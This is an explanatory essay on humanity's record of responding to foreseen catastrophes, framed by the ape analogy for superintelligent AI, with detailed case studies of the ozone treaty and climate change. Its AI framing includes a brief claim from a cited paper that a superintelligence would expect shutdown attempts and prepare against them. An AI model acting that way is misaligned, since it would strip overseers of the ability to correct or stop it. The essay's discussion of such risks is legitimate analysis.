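# Humanity's track record of acting on foreseen catastrophic threats

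## The claim that humans would see a threat coming and respond

Experts have several times warned of a catastrophe before it happened. Chemists warned that industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, physicists warned of a nuclear arms race, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic long before COVID-19. A threat is foreseen if credible experts publicly described it and its mechanism before the main harm occurred. Humanity's track record on foreseen threats is what governments, companies and scientists did after such warnings.

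This record now matters to a debate about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. People who fear such a system often compare humans facing it with apes facing humans. A common answer is that apes never knew humans were coming, whereas humans can see a danger ahead and organise against it. History offers a way to test that claim about human behaviour.

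### Apes, humans and machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turns the comparison into an argument in *If We Succeed* (2022). Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Humans will therefore have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. By power Russell means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. The worry is about as old as the computer. Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control.

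Russell called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to the passage that Emmons quotes in a forum post, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The machine need not hate anyone. A speaker in a Big Think video made the comparison that humans never conspired against gorillas and simply do not care about them enough.

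Some critics reject the comparison between AI's advantage over humans and humans' advantage over chimpanzees. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that one pair of species is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are clever, but this gives them nothing like human dominance over the leopards in their forests, which quite often kill them. The author suspects that some threshold separates humans from all other animals, but leaves open whether a second one separates humans from AI.

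In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that humans crossed a threshold when they acquired symbolic language and began to build on their ancestors' inventions. He calls these "zero-to-one" steps, which a species can take only once. For example, once a species has gone from no physics to physics, all its later progress in physics is refinement. He concludes that humans would not be as baffled by a superior machine as a chimpanzee is by politics. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who similarly argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans already have sciences of mind that apply to minds better than their own.

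People who argue from foresight concede more than Vinding does, since they accept that a machine might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. They argue that humans, unlike apes, know about the threat beforehand. Ancestral gorillas did not notice a neighbouring lineage getting cleverer, whereas humans are building the machines themselves and have discussed the danger since at least 1951. Bostrom also recognises this advantage, writing that "we get to make the first move".

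Humans can plan and bargain as well as foresee threats. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) reverses Russell's image by making the AI the gorilla, already in the room. The task for humans is then to design institutions (monitoring systems, checks and balances) in which its strength does good. Katja Grace (2023) disputes the saying that "we don't trade with ants". Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, and Grace roughly estimates that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. Humans don't make such deals because they can't explain the offer to the ants, an obstacle that would not exist between humans and an AI. Grace admits that humans may at some point have less to sell than ants would if ants could talk.

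The reply may not be able to rely much on last-minute rescue. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the idea that humanity will pass a series of checkpoints at which it can still intervene. It finds this unconvincing for checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, because such a system would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for that. If that is right, the outcome depends almost entirely on what people do early, when they have a warning but see little damage. Historical cases can at least show how people behave in that position, though they might not behave the same way with AI.

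### What apes can foresee

Apes had no warning of humans, but they can think beyond the present. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would prepare for a future need.

The apes first learned to get grapes out of a locked container by pushing a thin plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, as Science News' *Mental Leap* describes it, each ape entered a room where a Plexiglas panel blocked the container and four objects lay within reach: the pipe, a dowel, a plastic dish and a bowl. The ape could take something with it when it left. The researchers then removed the remaining objects and the panel, and an hour later they let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe, kept it for the hour and brought it back.

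Three bonobos and three orangutans each went through this 16 times. They succeeded 7 times on average, with individual totals ranging from 2 to 15. An orangutan named Dokana did best. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that when Mulcahy and Call extended the delay to 14 hours overnight, Dokana still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo named Kuno succeeded on 8 of 12 attempts. In a further experiment, the apes succeeded without seeing the container while they chose.

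To check whether the apes had merely learned to link the pipe with food, the researchers offered tools to apes that were new to the task and rewarded them for bringing back the right one, with no container to use it on. Most did not bring it, which suggests that the link between pipe and treat was not enough by itself. Daniel Povinelli, a specialist in ape cognition, was not convinced. He told Science News that the apes had trained with the pipe and had no experience of the other objects, and that most of them brought it back consistently only from about halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning an association. Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist who wrote the commentary published with the paper, called the apes' behavior the most extensive foresight yet shown in nonhuman primates. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific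 future tool use*, reported that researchers still had no consensus on whether animals plan for specific future events.

Observations in the wild suggest a similar range. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* found that the long calls of male orangutans indicate where they will travel over roughly the next day, and that other orangutans adjust their movements to match. Even on a generous reading, apes plan about a day ahead, for a meal or a route.

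A lone human looks further ahead than an orangutan that saves a pipe, but not far enough to discover a problem in the stratosphere. The larger difference is that people have built shared tools and institutions, which orangutans lack. Writing and instruments carry observations across generations, and science lets strangers check a warning. Public agencies keep watching for a threat after the person who first worried about it has retired or died, and laws and treaties bind people who would rather not cooperate. Vinding likewise traces human power more to what happens "between and around brains" than to the individual brain.

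However, institutions preserve only the knowledge that people record. Jared Diamond, a geographer at UCLA, gives the Maya as an example in his lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003). He explained that Maya writing recorded the conquests of kings but not droughts, so when a great drought struck around the year 800, nobody could draw on the experience of the drought of 592.

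### Four steps from warning to safety

"Humans would see it coming and respond" includes at least four claims. Somebody must notice the danger, enough people, including those with the power to act, must accept that it is real, they must act in time, and the action must work. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A species could therefore be good at every step and still fail more often than not.

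Vinding's case for human understanding mainly supports the first step, which humans can take and apes cannot. The remaining steps depend much more on politics and organisation, so humans' greater intelligence does little to show that they would complete them. Vinding warns against reading the essay as a reason for complacency about AI.

Diamond's lecture contains an earlier version of this scheme, in which a group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. He was responding to the historian Joseph Tainter, whose argument was very close to the reply about apes. Tainter doubted that environmental mismanagement could have caused ancient societies to collapse, because a complex society that sees its resources failing will presumably take rational steps. Diamond answered that these societies had mismanaged their resources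 in just this way.

He thought the third failure, not even trying, was perhaps the most common. A harmful practice often brings large, immediate profits to a few people and a small loss to each of many others. Until 1971, Montana did not require mining companies to clean up the mines they abandoned, and the companies dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds. The state then passed a cleanup law, but companies found that they could take out the ore and declare bankruptcy before the cleanup began, which left the public with billions of dollars in costs. In the four-step count, Montana got as far as acting, but its action did not work.

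### Terms for delay and cooperation

Response lag is the number of years between the first credible public warning and the first binding measure aimed at the threat. For asbestos in Britain, the lag was 33 years. The factory inspector Lucy Deane described the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and the country's first regulations on it came in 1931.

First measures are often weak, so adequate action needs a separate date. Action is adequate if it would remove most of the risk once governments carried it out. Britain reached that point only in 1998, a century after Deane's report, when the government decided to extend its asbestos ban to white asbestos. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001).

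A warning shot is a smaller event that makes a larger future danger vivid. The 1973 oil crisis was one for American drivers. By Diamond's account, they avoided gas-guzzling cars for a year or two and then forgot the crisis.

The other terms concern cooperation. In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each party gains more by leaving the effort to others. Diamond describes fishermen on an unregulated sea who each reason that any fish they leave will go to somebody else, so everyone overfishes. Free-riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, as when one boat catches as much as it can while the rest keep to a quota. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In a fishery, inspectors might weigh each boat's catch in the harbour.

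### Five questions and seven cases

The European Environment Agency's 2001 study covered fourteen hazards, asbestos among them, and put the same questions to the author of each chapter: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed, and what lessons remained. A similar list suits larger threats:

1. Who gave the warning, and when?
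2. What did governments and others do about it, and when?
3. What did the response cost?
4. How much harm came first?
5. What was the outcome?

The fourth question matters most to the argument about apes. People who act after thousands have died are learning from injury, which many animals can do. The reply to it works only if people act on the warning, because humanity might not get a second chance after losing control to a superintelligent AI.

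The seven cases are ozone depletion, climate change, the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, the nuclear arms race, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), asteroid impacts, and pandemics before COVID-19. In each case, experts publicly described the danger and its mechanism beforehand, and the harm they feared could have spread far beyond one country. No single person or laboratory could remove the danger. Each case left enough records to date the warnings and the responses.

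These threats differ in who stood to gain from them, which by Diamond's reasoning should affect whether anyone tries to stop them. Nobody profits from an asteroid, but whole economies run on fossil fuels. Atomic energy, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA are closest to AI in this respect, because their developers wanted what the technology could do.

The set also had to include successes, because the agency's fourteen hazards alone would make a poor test of human foresight. Every one was a "false negative", something that authorities treated as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The agency's editors also wanted cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary and invited industry representatives to submit some, but no suitable example emerged. The second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined such false alarms and found them rare compared with ignored warnings.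 Even with successes included, the seven famous cases are a hand-picked sample, so the share of them that ended well is not an estimate of how often humanity succeeds.

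## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

Most ozone lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet-B radiation, a cause of skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Of the seven cases, this is probably the strongest evidence that humans act on what they foresee, but the response was slower than the treaty's reputation suggests.

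### How chlorine destroys ozone

Industrial chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they were safe in a kitchen and useful in spray cans and foams and as solvents. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them, CFC-11, in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica. He wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

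Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went. Rain does not wash CFCs out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

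A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which sunlight produces by splitting other molecules. The two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine. The net result is O₃ + O → 2 O₂, and the chlorine atom can repeat the cycle. It does so, with interruptions when it gets tied up in less reactive compounds, until it sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then a single atom has typically destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules.

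Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs would remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Ozone loss would therefore continue for decades even after a complete and immediate ban, and waiting for proof of damage would add to the loss.

### Eleven years without a treaty

Molina and Rowland published their argument in *Nature* in June 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator for the protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American consumers had reduced their purchases of aerosol sprays by about two-thirds before federal rules took effect. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. The federal government banned most of them in March 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

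CFC manufacturers opposed regulation. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but argued that no such evidence existed. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration did not adopt the proposal. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

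Falling estimates of ozone loss made delay easier to defend and gave officials good reason to worry less. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984, after chemists had remeasured several reaction rates, it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. But a hole was already opening over Antarctica, through reactions that none of the models included. Meanwhile, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents offset most of the reduction from the spray bans.

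In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research but accepting no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep negotiating, aiming for a binding protocol by 1987.

### The hole and the treaty

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would make a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure.) A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors.

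No one had predicted a hole, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed changing winds that brought up ozone-poor air from below, others solar activity, and others chlorine. In 1986, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere were responsible. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that spring sunlight can break apart. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so the two-reaction cycle runs slowly. But chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up instead, and sunlight then releases their chlorine to destroy more ozone.

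In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole. The instruments recorded ozone dropping sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was close to a direct observation of chlorine destroying ozone. The team announced its findings on 30 September. By then, 24 countries and the European Community had already signed the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September.

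Benedick argues that the negotiators deliberately left the unexplained hole out of their deliberations, and that the treaty was preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical. The 1987 target date supports him, since governments had set it before Farman's paper appeared. But the hole was front-page news throughout the talks, and that warning probably influenced the ministers who had to approve the treaty. Nobody can say how strong the treaty would have been without the hole.

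The Montreal Protocol was not very strong as signed in 1987. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also had to freeze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. Because CFCs last so long, halving emissions would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. Harry Slaper and colleagues later calculated in *Nature* (1996) that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would have quadrupled by 2100 with no limits, and doubled under the 1987 terms.

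### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont had partly accepted the case for regulation before the treaty. In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. Nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were cheap and legal. American producers also feared that Congress would regulate them alone and they would lose the market to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind everyone.

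DuPont still resisted a full ban on CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere too, and linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

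Historians disagree about how far conscience motivated DuPont's support for a ban. Selling its patented replacements, the cynical explanation, can't have been its only motive, because they were years from the market and the company had opposed strict limits just three weeks earlier. But DuPont could give up CFCs much more easily than an oil company could give up oil. CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue, and customers who needed cooling would still need it after a ban.

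### A treaty that could tighten

The most useful part of the Montreal Protocol was the procedure for changing it. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. The member countries can then speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already controls. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the new schedule binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country must ratify for itself.

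The parties soon strengthened the Protocol. In London in June 1990, they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 in industrial countries. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline up to 1996 and added more chemicals. Slaper and colleagues calculated that under the Copenhagen rules, skin cancer rates would peak around 2060 at almost 10% above their earlier level and then decline. It is therefore reasonable to date adequate action to 1992, although the London agreement had already removed much of the risk.

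| Measure | Years after the 1974 warning | Years after discovery of the hole |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on most CFC sprays (March 1978) | 3.7 | – |
| Montreal Protocol signed (September 1987) | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| First international limits take effect (July 1989) | 15.0 | 4.1 |
| London phase-out agreed (June 1990) | 16.0 | 5.1 |
| Copenhagen rules agreed (November 1992) | 18.4 | 7.5 |

The United States took under four years to respond, and the world took thirteen. The global figure matters more because CFCs from any country reach the ozone layer over every other. For the first eleven of those thirteen years, no ozone hole was visible.

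Two other provisions dealt with free-riding. A country outside the treaty could have attracted CFC factories and sold the chemicals to everybody else, so the parties banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying out meant losing access to most of the world market, which would have been hard on poor countries that had done little to cause the problem. China and India refused to join without help, so in London the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs that poorer ones face in switching. Both countries joined within about two years. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

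Donors have paid the fund more than $4 billion since 1991, much less than the total cost of replacing CFCs. A 1997 study for Environment Canada estimated that cost at $235 billion worldwide through 2060. It estimated the avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting avoided skin cancers and cataracts. American officials had estimated before ratification that the United States would gain even if it acted alone.

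Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. Their model linked chemistry with winds and temperature. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, stable until then, fell to nearly zero within about five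 years because the air had become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Sunburning radiation in northern summers more than doubled by 2060.

Paul Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect of ultraviolet radiation on plants. The radiation damages leaves and slows growth, so without the protocol, forests and soils would have stored 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The carbon left in the air would have warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases and would have directly added another 1.7°C or so.

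Both simulations end in catastrophe, but they assume that companies go on expanding CFC production for decades while sunburn gets worse every summer. Some governments would surely have acted by then. Young's figures also depend on extrapolating from experiments in which plants received much smaller doses of radiation. The studies are good evidence of the size of the hazard, but weaker evidence of how much the treaty did to avert it, since spray bans and consumer pressure had begun before the treaty.

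Foresight worked in this case partly because the danger grew slowly enough for people to see it. That was luck, since nobody had chosen chlorine-based refrigerants to protect the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone roughly a hundred times more efficiently than chlorine. He said that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

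### The ozone layer in 2026

The Antarctic ozone hole still opens every southern spring. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States. At its greatest extent, on 18 September, it reached about 90% of the record set in 2000.

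Weather explains most of this. A ring of winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica each winter, and large atmospheric waves from below usually disturb it. In August and September 2026 these waves were unusually weak, so the vortex stayed large and ozone-destroying clouds had more room to form. Conditions were the reverse a year earlier, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Because the hole can vary this much from one year to the next, either year alone says little about the long-term trend.

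Chlorine levels are a better guide, and they are falling. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared. Newman told NOAA that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if there were as much chlorine as in 2000.

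The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. If the Antarctic date holds, recovery there will come 92 years after the first warning. The next assessment may revise these dates, and its full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues found in *Stratospheric Ozone* (2026) that the ozone layer in 2025 was broadly in line with expectations. But in the upper stratosphere, where chlorine has the most influence, recent ozone measurements are at the low end of model simulations, and the models may assume too little chlorine.

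### Cheating, exemptions and missing instruments

The treaty's hardest test so far was an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed in *Nature* that its concentration in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. About 13,000 extra tonnes were entering the air each year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon reported that staff at 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

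In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models, to trace the polluted air to its origin. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained 40–60% of the global increase. No one has located the rest, because most of the world is out of range of any station that could trace emissions this way.

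China inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and seized illegal stocks. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 average. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the episode had probably had very little effect on the ozone layer up to that point. If manufacturers had kept putting CFC-11 into foam, which leaks it slowly over decades, and phased it out only gradually over ten years, recovery would have come about two years later.

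This is reassuring for verification. Independent scientists caught a violation that no government had reported, and it stopped within about a year of publication. They could detect it because CFC-11 stays in the air for a long time and has no natural source. Even so, they took about five years to notice and publish.

Legal emissions may now matter more. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for other products), because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery at middle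 latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come around 2066, much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment, so the two evidently measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

Another gap is dichloromethane, a short-lived industrial solvent that the treaty does not control. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimated that emissions at their 2019 level would delay Antarctic ozone recovery by about five years compared with no emissions. Neither gap comes close to undoing the treaty, but each would delay recovery longer than the illegal CFC-11 did, and inspectors cannot stop either because the treaty allows both.

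The parties have been slow to close the feedstock exemption. At their November 2025 meeting they postponed a decision on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, with the rest coming from earlier unspent funds. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

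Meanwhile, WMO warned in September 2026 that the network of ground stations that track the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In Kigali the parties discussed adding stations to measure controlled gases in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but they could not agree on terms for the host countries and adopted no decision. In July 2026 delegates also heard that the Ozone Secretariat could fall below its required cash reserve by 2031 and become unable to operate, 35 years before the Antarctic hole is due to close.

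## Climate change

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, so adding it to the air warms the planet. People add it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Like CFCs, it lasts a very long time in the atmosphere and does the same harm whichever country emits it. Scientists warned the US government about it nine years before Molina and Rowland's paper on the ozone layer, and governments adopted a climate treaty five years after the Montreal Protocol. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since the climate treaty was adopted.

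### Warnings from 1896 to 1988

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. He also noticed that each further doubling would add about the same amount again. In modern notation:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, C is a later one, and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of the concentration. Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. He expected coal to take a very long time to double the concentration, and in a later book he looked forward to milder weather and better harvests. He had found the mechanism and predicted warming, but he saw no danger in it.

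For decades most scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb nearly all the extra carbon dioxide. In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from any factory, and within a few years he showed that its concentration was rising. The average for 1959 was about 316 parts per million. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives 427.7 parts per million for 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

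President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution in November 1965, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by Keeling, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and others. They expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to be about a quarter above its nineteenth-century level by 2000, and warned of changes in climate that could harm people, including melting ice caps and rising seas. The report is a reasonable choice for the first credible public warning. The only remedy the panel discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of about $500 million a year, and it did not suggest burning less fuel.

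In 1979 a review group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney for the US National Academy of Sciences compared results from two computer models. After allowing for the models' errors, the group put S, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. The foreword warned that the oceans would delay the warming, so waiting to see it might mean waiting until it was too late. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. At the 2026 concentration, 1.54 times the preindustrial level, Charney's central value implies about 1.9°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone (3 × log₂ 1.54), and his two limits imply 0.9 and 2.8°C. For forty years, people who wanted to delay action could point to the low end of Charney's range.

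On 23 June 1988, during a summer of drought and record heat, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not natural variation. His testimony made front pages. Days later, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third instead.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

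Oil companies had the same information. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) collected every known temperature projection that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and journal articles. It compared them with observed temperatures, both directly and after correcting for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. Depending on the test, 63–83% of the projections were accurate. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to the observed rate. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, the company's projections averaged 72%, and Hansen's from 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

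Exxon's leaders stressed doubt in public. In October 1997, Exxon chairman Lee Raymond told an oil congress in Beijing that waiting twenty years to act would very probably make no significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. Governments were due to meet in Kyoto two months later to agree on emission limits. Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against binding emission cuts. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

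The study is strong evidence that Exxon's scientists accepted the danger while its executives disputed it. It is not evidence that Exxon held a secret, because its scientists published some of these projections and others came from academic models that any government could consult. The campaign probably slowed acceptance by people with the power to act, which is the second of the four steps from warning to safety. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because American politicians also objected to the price of acting.

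### Three treaties

The table sets annual emissions from fossil fuels and cement beside the main dates. The figures before 2026 are rounded.

| Year | Event | Billion tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's calculation | 1.5 |
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 11 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 22 |
| 1992 | Framework Convention | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
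| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 36 |
| 2026 | Projection | 38.2 |

More than half of all the carbon dioxide that people have ever released from fossil fuels has entered the air since 1992.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992, set the goal of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. It required countries to report their emissions and to have policies for limiting them. Industrial countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

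The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding limits. Industrial countries agreed to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below 1990 levels on average, with cuts of 7% for the United States and 8% for the European Union. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions but not those of developing countries, and President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification. It took effect in 2005 without the United States.

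In 2007, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein expected widespread violations of the Kyoto Protocol. A 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took part throughout had complied, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. Compliance was fairly cheap because Russian and eastern European emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy after 1990, and the 2008 recession reduced emissions in the other countries. Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew.

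Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, nearly every country has to submit a plan for its emissions, renew it every five years and report on progress. Governments also agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. But each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

If the warning dates from 1965, the first national measure, Finland's carbon tax of 1990, came 25 years later, and the first binding international measure came after 32 years. By comparison, the ozone treaty came 13 years after the warning about ozone depletion. Governments have not yet taken adequate action on climate change.

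### Why the ozone treaty was not repeated

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States determined the outcome of both the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change by weighing its own costs and benefits. He drew on estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

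| Estimated effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Net | +$3,554 billion | −$313 billion |

By these figures, each dollar Americans spent on protecting the ozone layer would return about $170, while each dollar spent on the Kyoto Protocol would return about 4 cents. The United States would have gained over a trillion dollars by cutting CFCs even if no other country had.

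On these estimates, the United States would have lost from Kyoto even if its own compliance had guaranteed everyone else's. As Sunstein points out, this made Kyoto harder than the usual account of climate change as a collective-action problem, in which every country would gain from a binding deal. Inspections and penalties for cheating could not have removed the US loss.

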